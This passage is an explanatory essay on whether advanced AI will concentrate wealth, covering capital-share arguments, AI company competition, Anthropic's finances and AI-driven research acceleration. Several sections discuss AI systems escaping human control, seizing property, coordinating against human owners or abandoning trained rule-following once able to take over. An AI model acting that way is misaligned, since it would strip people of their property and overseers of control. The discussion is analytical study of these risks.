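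Better access would narrow the gap but not close it. Trammell accepts that AI could help small investors by making companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. In the example of the two families, if both earned the same returns, the gap after 50 years would be 6.6 to one instead of almost ten to one.

Poorer households' main asset is often a home, which Trammell considers a bad investment for an automated economy. An ordinary house does not help make chips, robots or electricity. Most of its price pays for an ageing building or, in a city, for being near other people and their jobs. Bare land is much cheaper. The $411,000 price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a home does save a family from paying rent, which would matter a great deal if wages fell, but it would not give the family a growing income.

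### Can capital keep growing without limit?

Albrecht replied in January 2026 that Trammell and Patel jump from "machines will replace workers more easily" to "workers will receive almost none of the income". He analyzes capital using supply and demand. Firms pay less for each extra machine because it adds less to output. Savers pay for new machines as long as the return compensates them for waiting. He puts that minimum return at 3 to 5% a year, after subtracting the value that machines lose as they age. Capital stops growing when the return falls to this minimum.

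He describes three scenarios:

- In scenario A, the historical one, machines need workers. Returns fall quickly as capital accumulates, and the capital share stays around 30 to 40%.
- In scenario B, machines replace workers easily. The capital share rises to perhaps 50, 60 or 70%, but returns eventually fall far enough to stop the growth of capital, and wages still matter.
- In scenario C, returns never fall that far. Capital grows without limit and labour's share shrinks towards zero.

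Scenario C requires R > δ + θ. Here R is the lowest the yearly return on capital can fall, however much capital there is, δ (delta) is depreciation, and θ (theta) is the return savers want for waiting. The condition has to hold at every level of capital, so one permanently scarce input, such as land, could make it fail.

Depreciation includes obsolescence as well as wear. A computer chip may lose 5% of its value a year to wear and another 20 to 30% because newer chips are better. If total depreciation is 30% and savers want a 3% return, machines have to earn 33% a year before anyone will invest in more of them. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also raises this required return.

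In the output formula used for the wage example, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a = 1/3 and one unit of labour, the yearly return on capital is 1/9 + (2/9)/√K. The return falls as capital, K, grows, but never below 11%. Suppose savers want 3% after depreciation.

| Yearly depreciation | Return needed | Capital stops growing at | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | no limit | approaches 100% |
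| 12% | 15% | about 33 units | 74% |
| 30% | 33% | about 1 unit | 34% |

Machines replace workers equally easily in all three rows, yet the outcomes range from scenario C to something close to today's economy, so Albrecht is right that easy substitution is not enough to produce scenario C.

Albrecht's argument about obsolescence is weaker because it holds the productivity of new machines fixed. Chips become obsolete when the same money buys a better one. If that continues, each pound invested buys more computing every year, which raises the return on investment as well as the return needed to offset obsolescence. Albrecht's best answer is that buyers may value the trillionth chip much less than the first. The outcome therefore depends on whether the value of extra computing falls faster than its cost, which nobody can yet measure for an economy that does not need workers.

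A 33% hurdle is also low if machines can copy themselves quickly. A robot factory that built a complete copy of itself in a year, using nothing scarce, would earn 100% a year before depreciation, while one that took four years would earn about 25%, which is below the hurdle. Trammell accepts that chips lose about 30% of their value a year and still expects returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%.

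Land and other natural resources may eventually limit growth. Trammell estimates that they account for about 5% of world income today. He thinks this share could stay low for a long time, though he presumes it would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. The income would then go to the owners of land and minerals, which would not help people who own neither.

Albrecht describes another route to a labour share of zero, in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers and labour becomes worthless however little capital there is. He overstates this case, because wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model even though computers are perfect substitutes for workers in the long run.

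The biggest limitation of Albrecht's reply is its use of the capital share to measure inequality, a simplification he acknowledges. Inequality could reach a record level without scenario C. If capital received 74% of income, as in the middle row of the table, and people owned capital as unequally as they now own company shares, the income Gini would be about 0.67, above South Africa's record of 0.63, even if everyone earned the same wage.

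Ownership could also keep concentrating after total capital stopped growing. If some families are content with a 3% return and others want 5%, the more patient families will keep buying assets from the others.

Trammell and Patel's claim that owners will eventually receive almost everything therefore depends on scenario C. Their weaker claim, that ownership will become much more unequal, requires only that differences in saving or returns last and that no tax or upheaval is large enough to offset them. Albrecht's case for labour keeping a share well above zero requires a scarce resource, or obsolescence that outpaces the gains from better machines. He says he has no idea which outcome is more likely.

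### Would today's property rights survive?

All of this assumes that today's shareholders will still own their shares, in a sense that matters, after machines become far more capable than people. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds that implausible in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He writes that it would be odd for AI to acquire such abilities and still obey human owners under the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of AI, or that abundance would change what they mean by property.

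In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but not the scenario they apply it to. He lists assumptions they leave unstated, including that humans survive, that humans rather than AI systems hold most of the capital, that humans can still make sensible decisions about it, and that others will respect their claims at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

Jan Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or company, and that it has force because the state can detect violations and is willing and able to punish them. Assuming stable property therefore also means assuming something about who governs. Kulveit calculates that a forecast resting on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding. The calculation uses illustrative numbers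 and treats the assumptions as independent. Some of the assumptions could also fail without making wealth more equal. If a dictator seized every factory, Trammell and Patel would be wrong about how wealth concentrates, but ownership would be even more concentrated.

People could lose their property by force. Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (2026) compares future shareholders to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from the better-armed Spanish. Lermen also doubts that a chief executive with personal control of a superhuman AI would resign because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

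Human owners could also lose their share of the world's wealth without any theft if the law allowed AI systems to own capital. An AI owner that earned 10% a year and spent nothing would turn £1 million into £117 million in 50 years, compared with £47 million for the thriftier of the two families. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital under such a law. He applies Trammell's reasoning about patient savers to owners that don't need to buy food.

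Guive Assadi gives the best defence of human ownership in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that many separate AI systems would have reason to respect it, because each would fear being the next victim if seizing property became normal. For example, the other American states could easily defeat Alaska and take about $1 trillion of property. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because doing so would destroy trust in everyone's property.

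The defence fails if one AI system becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, or if many AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly. It might also fail if they agree to protect only one another's property. Assadi thinks human owners would be safest if AI developed gradually within human institutions. At the start of 2026, he guessed there was a 5 to 10% chance of a runaway improvement in software, which would prevent this. He would also give AI systems property rights, so that they would have something to lose if the law collapsed. People might then keep everything they own but hold a shrinking share of total wealth.

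A commenter on Lermen's essay suggests a more ordinary reason for continuity, which is that AI companies may build systems that follow published rules and obey the law, and that both the companies and the politicians who oversee them have an interest in preserving the existing order. Lermen replies that developers wrote those rules for chatbots, and that training a system to follow them in conversation does not show that it would follow them when it could take over.

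AI could also end private fortunes in a way most people would welcome. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers whether superhuman systems might be so benevolent that they level out inequalities, either immediately or over a generation or two. The author is not optimistic, because companies would have to let their AI act on its own moral judgement.

The property-rights objection is strong against forecasts for the 22nd century, but much weaker for the years in which courts still work and companies still need investors. People without capital would also be unlikely to benefit if property rights were overturned, since most ways of doing that would give the wealth to whoever had the most force.

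### Would inequality matter if everyone had plenty?

Thompson asks why anyone should mind not owning the robots if robots can supply every material need. One reason is that an economy able to produce enough for everyone does not automatically give everyone the means to buy it. Mowshowitz, who generally favours free markets, points out that people with neither wages nor capital would starve even as prices fell, unless someone supported them. He adds that in such a rich world a very small tax would support everyone comfortably. Whether voters could still impose that tax is a political question.

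If that support existed, the remaining inequality would be relative. Mowshowitz reports Patel's view that it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else could live on $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that bargain if the political system were stable enough for him to enjoy the money in peace. He cites a recent analysis of many studies that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. But no society on record has had an income Gini near 0.95, so those studies could not cover inequality that extreme.

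Thompson agrees that people judge their lives by comparison. His first flight, at about ten, gave him status in his small Wisconsin town because many of his friends had never flown. Social media now shows everyone the lives of the very rich. But he thinks anyone who expects envy to survive abundance should expect the taste for human work to survive too. He offers podcasts and art as examples, and notes that OpenAI's video app Sora had slipped to 59th in Apple's App Store. One app's ranking is weak evidence, and a taste for human work would do more to raise wages than to spread ownership of capital, since musicians could earn a good living even if a few families owned all the land and machines.

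Some economists would look at what people consume rather than what they own. A billionaire who lives in a small flat and reinvests everything else consumes little that other people could have used. In the example of the two families, the one with the faster-growing fortune spent less than the other for 19 years. But during those years it could have used its capital to buy a newspaper or fund a candidate, for example.

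The objection to inequality that Mowshowitz takes most seriously is that the rich can turn their money into political power. He quotes Paul Graham, an investor in technology start-ups, who used to say that technology billionaires did not do this because they only wanted to improve their products. Graham now says that some have tilted elections, paid for pardons and bought news media, though he thinks this is still rare.

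The main concern in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is that governments and companies will have less reason to look after people once they no longer need people's labour, while AI makes those already in power more effective and harder to remove. On this view, even equal shareholdings would not protect people if shareholders could not enforce their claims.

Inequality could also weaken the property rights that large fortunes depend on. A commenter on *Dos Capital* argues that people respect ownership while they have some stake in the existing order, and that property has never stayed secure for long once large parts of a population felt they had no such stake. The rich therefore had a practical reason to share in the past, but they would have less reason if machines could guard their property.

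## Will competition between AI companies spread the gains?

If several AI companies offer nearly the same service, each can win customers by undercutting the others, and the price falls until it barely covers the cost. Most of the value then goes to the people and businesses that use the service rather than to the companies that own the machines.

### Who keeps the value?

Suppose a customer would pay up to $50 to have an AI system check a contract, and the check costs the AI company $2 in computing. That leaves $48 to divide between them. If several companies do the job equally well, one that charges $10 will lose the customer to one that charges $9, and companies will keep undercutting each other until the price is near $2. The customer then keeps almost all of the $48. A monopolist that knew what the check was worth to the customer could charge just under $50 and keep almost all of the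 $48.

Companies seldom know what each customer would pay. Suppose instead that 100 customers value the check at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $50. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at $26.

| | Price | Customers who buy | Customers keep | Company keeps | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $2 | 96 | $2,304 | $0 | $0 |
| Monopoly, one price for all | $26 | 48 | $576 | $1,152 | $576 |
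| Monopoly, a separate price for each customer | $2 to $50 | 96 | $0 | $2,304 | $0 |

At the single monopoly price, half of the possible gain goes to the company and a quarter to customers. The last quarter is lost because 48 people who would have paid more than the $2 cost don't buy.

Real markets usually fall in between. Suppose a rival's older model does the job slightly worse, so the result is worth $45, and the rival charges its cost of $2. A customer who chooses the rival gains $43, so the leading company can charge at most $7 and keeps $5. If the older model can't do the job at all, the leader can charge close to $50. Profit therefore depends on how much better a model is than the cheapest alternative.

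In the past, most of the gains from new technology have gone to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that companies kept only about 2% of the value created by their technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. In the contract example, that share of the $48 would be about $1. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first and then lost about a fifth of their extra profit each year.

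AI companies copy one another's methods within months, which suggests that they might keep even less than the 2% of value that Nordhaus estimated innovators keep. But 2% is an average for a whole economy, and some innovators kept far more. If AI added as much value each year as the whole world now produces, about $110 trillion, 2% would still be $2.2 trillion a year, perhaps shared among a handful of companies. Their owners would also receive the ordinary return on investment, which Nordhaus's estimate excludes.

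### Why one company might end up with the market

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why fierce competition between AI developers might not last. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains users. Economists call this an economy of scale.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each task costs $2 to serve. If customers want a billion tasks, one company can cover its costs by charging $3 per task. Two companies that each train a model and split the customers evenly would have to charge $4. A market that one company can serve at a lower total cost than two could is a natural monopoly. Railways are the classic example, because a second track beside the first would be expensive to build and the two would split the same traffic.

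AI also has economies of scope, meaning that one product can serve many markets. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. A company that already has a model can enter a new market by training it further on relevant data, while a newcomer serving only that market would first have to pay for a whole model.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled each year for about 15 years. As that cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. The market is growing too, and they think it is unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

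They also fear that one or two companies will come to dominate the market, as happened with many digital platforms in the 2000s. Several companies lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. Most gave up once the losses became unsustainable, and the one or two that remained could charge what they liked. If AI follows the same course, companies are keeping prices low now so that they can outlast their rivals and charge high prices later. Observers described the AI market in similar terms in 2024, when leading developers' prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running their models.

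The AI industry showed signs of a shake-out in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had built its own models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals.

The AI market is less likely than social media to tip toward one dominant company, because network effects are weak in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Customers do tend to stay with what they know, which protects a company that is already ahead. AI systems that help build their own successors could protect it much more.

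### The case against a natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that the industry is not a natural monopoly, though it looks like one at first. They note that most monopoly forecasts by economists and lawyers, including Korinek and Vipra's, came before cheap open-weight models appeared and before developers changed how they train their best systems. Their argument rests on three features of the industry.

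**Followers can catch up cheaply.** OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind the model, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge for V3.

They give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, the cost of training a model to a given standard has been halving about every eight months. Second, capability follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's errors by about the same proportion. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have only 12% more error.

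Data from the research group Epoch AI suggest that followers sometimes need even less computation. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation as OpenAI, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If the computation needed halves every eight months, the five-month gap would explain a reduction of less than half, so Moonshot must have reduced its computation in other ways too, perhaps by learning from the leaders' models.

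A small difference in quality can still be worth a lot. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a system that gets each step right 98% of the time. Following the leaders also becomes more expensive as they spend more. If spending at the frontier triples every year, a company has to triple its own budget every year to keep spending a tenth as much.

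Goldstein and Salib's best point about cost is that a larger market spreads the expense of duplicate training over more tasks. In the earlier example, duplicating the $1 billion of training added $1 to the price of each task because there were only a billion. With 100 billion tasks, one company could charge $2.01 and two could charge $2.02. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare that with perhaps $5 billion a year to serve OpenAI's users and over $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. Their figures are rough, but a training bill of that size would not keep a well-funded rival out of the market.

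**User data matters less than it did.** Developers now improve their best models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts hard problems with answers that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. A company can build the good problems and checks this requires without having many users. A small lead is therefore less likely to grow until nobody can catch up, as it could if more users meant more data, a better model and then still more users.

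Korinek and Vipra had already concluded that user data was not the main source of better models, so the two papers largely agree on this point. User data could become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person over video, and they accept that such training might depend on access to people doing real jobs.

**Some market power may be useful.** Work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how innovation drives growth, suggests that companies innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from their innovations. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near that point, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper competitors a few months behind. They recommend that governments do nothing about market power for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural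 monopoly.

This last argument is about whether temporary monopoly profits do harm, and it gives no reason to expect them to be small. Someone worried about concentrated wealth could accept the argument and still object to who receives the profits.

Goldstein and Salib add that AI products differ in ways customers care about. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, so the market can support more than one company even if a single one would be cheaper.

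### How long do leads last?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

The count of 17 covers models, so it includes some that overtook another model from the same company. In February 2026, for example, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later with 157.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed that in April with 159.4. The uncertainty ranges around these three scores overlap almost entirely, which makes the count a weaker measure of who was ahead. The overlap also strengthens the case that customers had close substitutes to choose from.

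The lag between frontier and open-weight models shows how long a developer can charge for an advantage before anyone can download something similar. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier frontier models, and found an average lag of four months. Its earlier study, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the older model was clearly better in a statistical test. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that leading companies do not always release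 their best systems.

The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for attacking and defending computers, as of October 2026, and about seven months for judging from photographs how someone is assembling IKEA furniture.

These lags are short compared with the life of a patent or a railway. They fit Goldstein and Salib's account of the model market much better than the idea that GPT-4's early lead would be permanent. But the lags are short partly because a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to give away models that are expensive to build. Meta did the same with its Llama models when it was behind, partly because it made its money from advertising. A developer that caught up might prefer to charge for its models.

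### Have prices fallen?

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to Korinek and Vipra, the cost of generating a given amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell by 92% in less than 18 months. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, while the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August 2025. They describe this as an eightfold fall in about eight months, but Epoch AI dates o3's release to April 2025, which means the fall took less than four months.

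Customers pay for finished work, though, and it is disputed whether that is getting cheaper. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, so they use many more tokens than earlier models. If the price per token falls eightfold but a job takes ten times as many tokens, the job costs 25% more.

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on which jobs one compares. Work that the best models of 2024 could do is probably much cheaper now, because small and open-weight models can do it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. But businesses give newer models longer and harder jobs, so their bills can rise even as the price of any particular job falls. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on copies not yet updated.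 Each attack cost roughly $1,000, even though anyone can download the model.

Falling prices are also weak evidence of competition, because even a monopolist passes on part of any cost saving. In the table above, if the cost of serving a task fell from $2 to $1, the single monopoly price would fall from $26 to $25.50, while the competitive price would fall by half. To tell monopoly from competition, one needs to know how far prices are above costs.

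### What do AI companies earn?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026, before its shares went on sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for the gain investors had made as their notes and similar contracts, which they could turn into shares, rose in value.

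The ordinary business lost $693 million, or 4% of revenue, but had become profitable by the end of the period. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, a margin of about 8%.

These margins are much lower than a monopolist's would usually be, but they come after Anthropic has paid for research and for training its next models. The profit on each answer is higher. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, they would have paid $1.82 for each dollar of computing. In the contract example, a task that costs $2 would then be priced at $3.64 or more. This markup is compatible with strong competition, because a company with heavy fixed costs has to charge more than the cost of serving each customer to survive. A price of $3.64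 would also leave customers with about $46 of the $48.

Anthropic's growth suggests that the AI market has not yet tipped toward a dominant firm. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of spending on generative AI, according to Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was more than twice that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI also grew quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that its annualized revenue was over $25 billion in March 2026.

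The contract example suggests why customers spend so much on models when they could download something nearly as good. A customer pays a lot for the leading model only when the older one does the job badly or not at all, as was the case for many long programming jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that this is changing. They wrote in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

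If they are right, Anthropic will have to keep moving ahead or cut its prices. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. One quarter of data is not enough to show that cheaper models caused the slowdown.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Competition between model developers does not guarantee low prices if they all depend on the same supplier. Suppose a dominant chip maker raised its prices until the contract check cost $6 in computing. Every developer would have to charge at least $6. The customer would keep $44, the chip maker would gain $4, and the developers would earn no more than before.

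Chips are the most concentrated layer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. The estimate excludes the chips Google designs for its own use. Nvidia relies on companies that dominate earlier stages of production, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print their circuits.

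Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets are substantially more concentrated than the market for models. They exclude these markets from their argument and take no position on how the chip companies will fare. Nvidia's high margins give AMD, Intel and Google a strong reason to compete with it, but a factory for advanced chips is much harder to copy than a training method.

Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI while building its own rival models. Anthropic has spread its contracts more widely, with deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and three other suppliers, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms. Kahawatungu puts the total value of these deals at about $637 billion. But Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind the Grok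 models, also compete with Anthropic for customers.

Vertical integration means one company owns successive stages of production, as Google does with chips, data centres, models and products such as Gmail. It can harm competition if the company denies rivals something they need, but it can also lower prices. If a chip monopolist and a model monopolist set their prices separately for the 100 customers in the table, each would add its own markup and customers would pay $38. A single company that owned both would charge $26, because a high model price would also reduce its own chip sales. If there were competition in both chips and models, customers would pay only $2.

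Applications are the products that people use directly. Google and Microsoft have an advantage in distributing them, because they can add AI to email and office software that millions of people already use. A company selling an independent writing assistant has to persuade those people to try a new product. AI developers can also favour some businesses over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4 while their competitors had to wait. On the other hand, Goldstein and Salib think AI may reduce the money and staff needed to start a company, which would help small companies.

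Many of the customers that gain from cheap AI are large companies. More than half of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. An insurer that saves money on processing claims may cut its premiums if other insurers do the same, but if it has little competition, its shareholders keep most of the saving.

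### What have competition authorities done?

Korinek and Vipra describe a series of actions by regulators in 2024. In January, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In July, American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about control of chips, data and other inputs. The US Department of Justice also investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps customers get more work out of their chips. Nvidia completed the purchase that December.

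In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly barred the company from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. Phone makers that install Gemini therefore remain free to offer rival AI assistants too.

Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to block takeovers in advance, because undoing one later often comes too late. They also suggest common technical standards, to make switching between models easier, and some compulsory data sharing, though this can conflict with privacy law. Publishing models openly would also help competition, but they would put safety first if a model were capable of serious harm.

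Other scholars propose regulating AI companies like electricity suppliers, with controls on price and quality. Goldstein and Salib argue that this would suit a stable industry much better than one in which experts disagree about what to build next. Their objection is strongest while the lead changes every few weeks and would be much weaker if one company stayed ahead for years.

### Would lower prices spread wealth?

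Goldstein and Salib describe, as one possibility among many, a future in which fierce competition between AI companies makes wealth more equal. Almost everyone except investors in AI does well. The world economy grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045, about six times its present size. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition cuts their profit margins to 1%, like those of American grocery stores. Each therefore earns $100 billion in profit, about 0.015% of the world economy.

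The other 99% of the companies' revenue, $39.6 trillion a year, pays for energy and compute. That money goes to whoever owns the power stations, data centres, chip factories and land, and to anyone who still works there. Goldstein and Salib accept that a dominant supplier could capture some of the gains. But owners would receive a large income even if every supplier faced competition, because competition removes only the profit above an ordinary return. In the earlier example of growing capital, the owners' share of income rose from 33% to 61% under perfect competition when machines were easy to substitute for workers.

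Lower prices also help people as customers, but automation can hurt the same people as workers. Suppose a paralegal used to charge $40 to check a contract, and competing AI companies now do it for $2. The customer saves $38, while the paralegal loses $40, or less if she finds other work. If prices fall this way throughout the economy, she also gains from cheaper goods, but her gain depends on how much money she has to spend.

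Competition determines which companies win but does little to change how many people own them. The wealthiest 1% of Americans hold more than half of the shares that households own, and large investors often back several rivals at once. By 2024, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Inflection and the French developer Mistral. If one of these companies takes customers from another, much of the money stays with the same investors.

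But it can make those investors poorer as a group. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week in October 2026, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Someone who buys at $1.5 trillion and wants a return of 8% a year needs the company to earn $120 billion a year, and more if the profits arrive slowly. That already exceeds the $100 billion that Goldstein and Salib imagine for 2045. If competition is as strong as in their scenario, many of Anthropic's new shareholders have paid too much.

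Control of the companies is more concentrated than ownership. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and thinks they and the employees together could overrule the trust. Anthropic has also promised a public benefit fund 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The fund could spread some of the income from Anthropic without giving the public a say in what the company builds.

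## Could one company or country pull too far ahead to be caught?

Rival developers have usually caught up with the leading AI model within months. That might change if AI took over AI research, because the company with the best model would then also have the best researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design even better machines, leading to a rapid rise in capability that he called an "intelligence explosion."

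### How the feedback loop works

When researchers find a better training method, they can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model can help them find the next method. But each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up by itself only if the models' help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this balance as a single number, E. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much compute to train an equally capable model. E is the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when efficiency is 1% higher, with no extra researchers or chips. If E is 1, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage every year. If E is above 1, the growth rate itself rises, which they call self-sustaining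 acceleration. If E is below 1, growth slows unless the developer keeps adding researchers and chips.

E has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. AI research has an extra source of feedback because better algorithms produce better models, which then do some of the research. Even so, fully automating research would not guarantee Good's explosion, because progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

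### When does a small lead grow?

Suppose a follower makes exactly the same progress as the leader, one year later. Whether the gap between them grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how the pace of that progress changes over time.

| E | How output grows | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | By the same amount each year | 1.11 to 1 after ten years, 1.01 to 1 after a hundred |
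| 1 | By the same percentage each year, here 10% | 1.1 to 1 at all times |
| 2 | As 1/(T−t) | 1.1 to 1 ten years before T, 2 to 1 one year before, 11 to 1 about five weeks before |

In the last row, t is the current date and T is the date on which the formula gives infinite output. Ten years before T, the leader produces 1/10 and the follower, who is one year behind, produces 1/11. A tenth of a year before T, the leader produces 10 and the follower about 0.9. The follower is still one year behind, but each year of progress adds more output than the one before.

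Fast growth alone doesn't widen a leader's relative lead. If one company is a year ahead of another and both double their output every year, the leader always produces twice as much as the follower. That is a bigger advantage than at 10% growth, where the leader would always produce 10% more.

A short lead also leaves little time to exploit it. A leader only three months ahead would reach the 11 to 1 advantage nine days before T. Since nothing can produce an infinite amount, growth has to fall below what the formula predicts before T, perhaps long before. If both companies face the same limit, the follower reaches it a year after the leader and the gap closes. A temporary advantage would have lasting effects mainly if the leader used it to get something that rivals couldn't take back, such as most of the world's chips.

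The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that share improvements, and finds that the field can speed up its own progress even when no single organisation could. In that case an intelligence explosion would include followers, and a company that stopped exchanging ideas with the others might be left out of it.

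### How much of AI research does AI already do?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. The exception is a November 2026 study by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that share.

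Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate is just short of a doubling, and its interval extends well above and below that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

The other measures cover smaller parts of the work. Several come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic later added an index of how much research its Claude models lead, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. OpenAI's figure comes from its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote.

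| Who measured it | What they measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its new code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Ignores how much the code matters |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own output with AI, compared with none | Median of about 4 times, March 2026 | 130 people judging themselves |
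| Anthropic | How much Claude could speed up code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the test |
| Anthropic | How often Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Based on the company's own records |
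| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent running AI for internal coding | Grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI gave no starting level |

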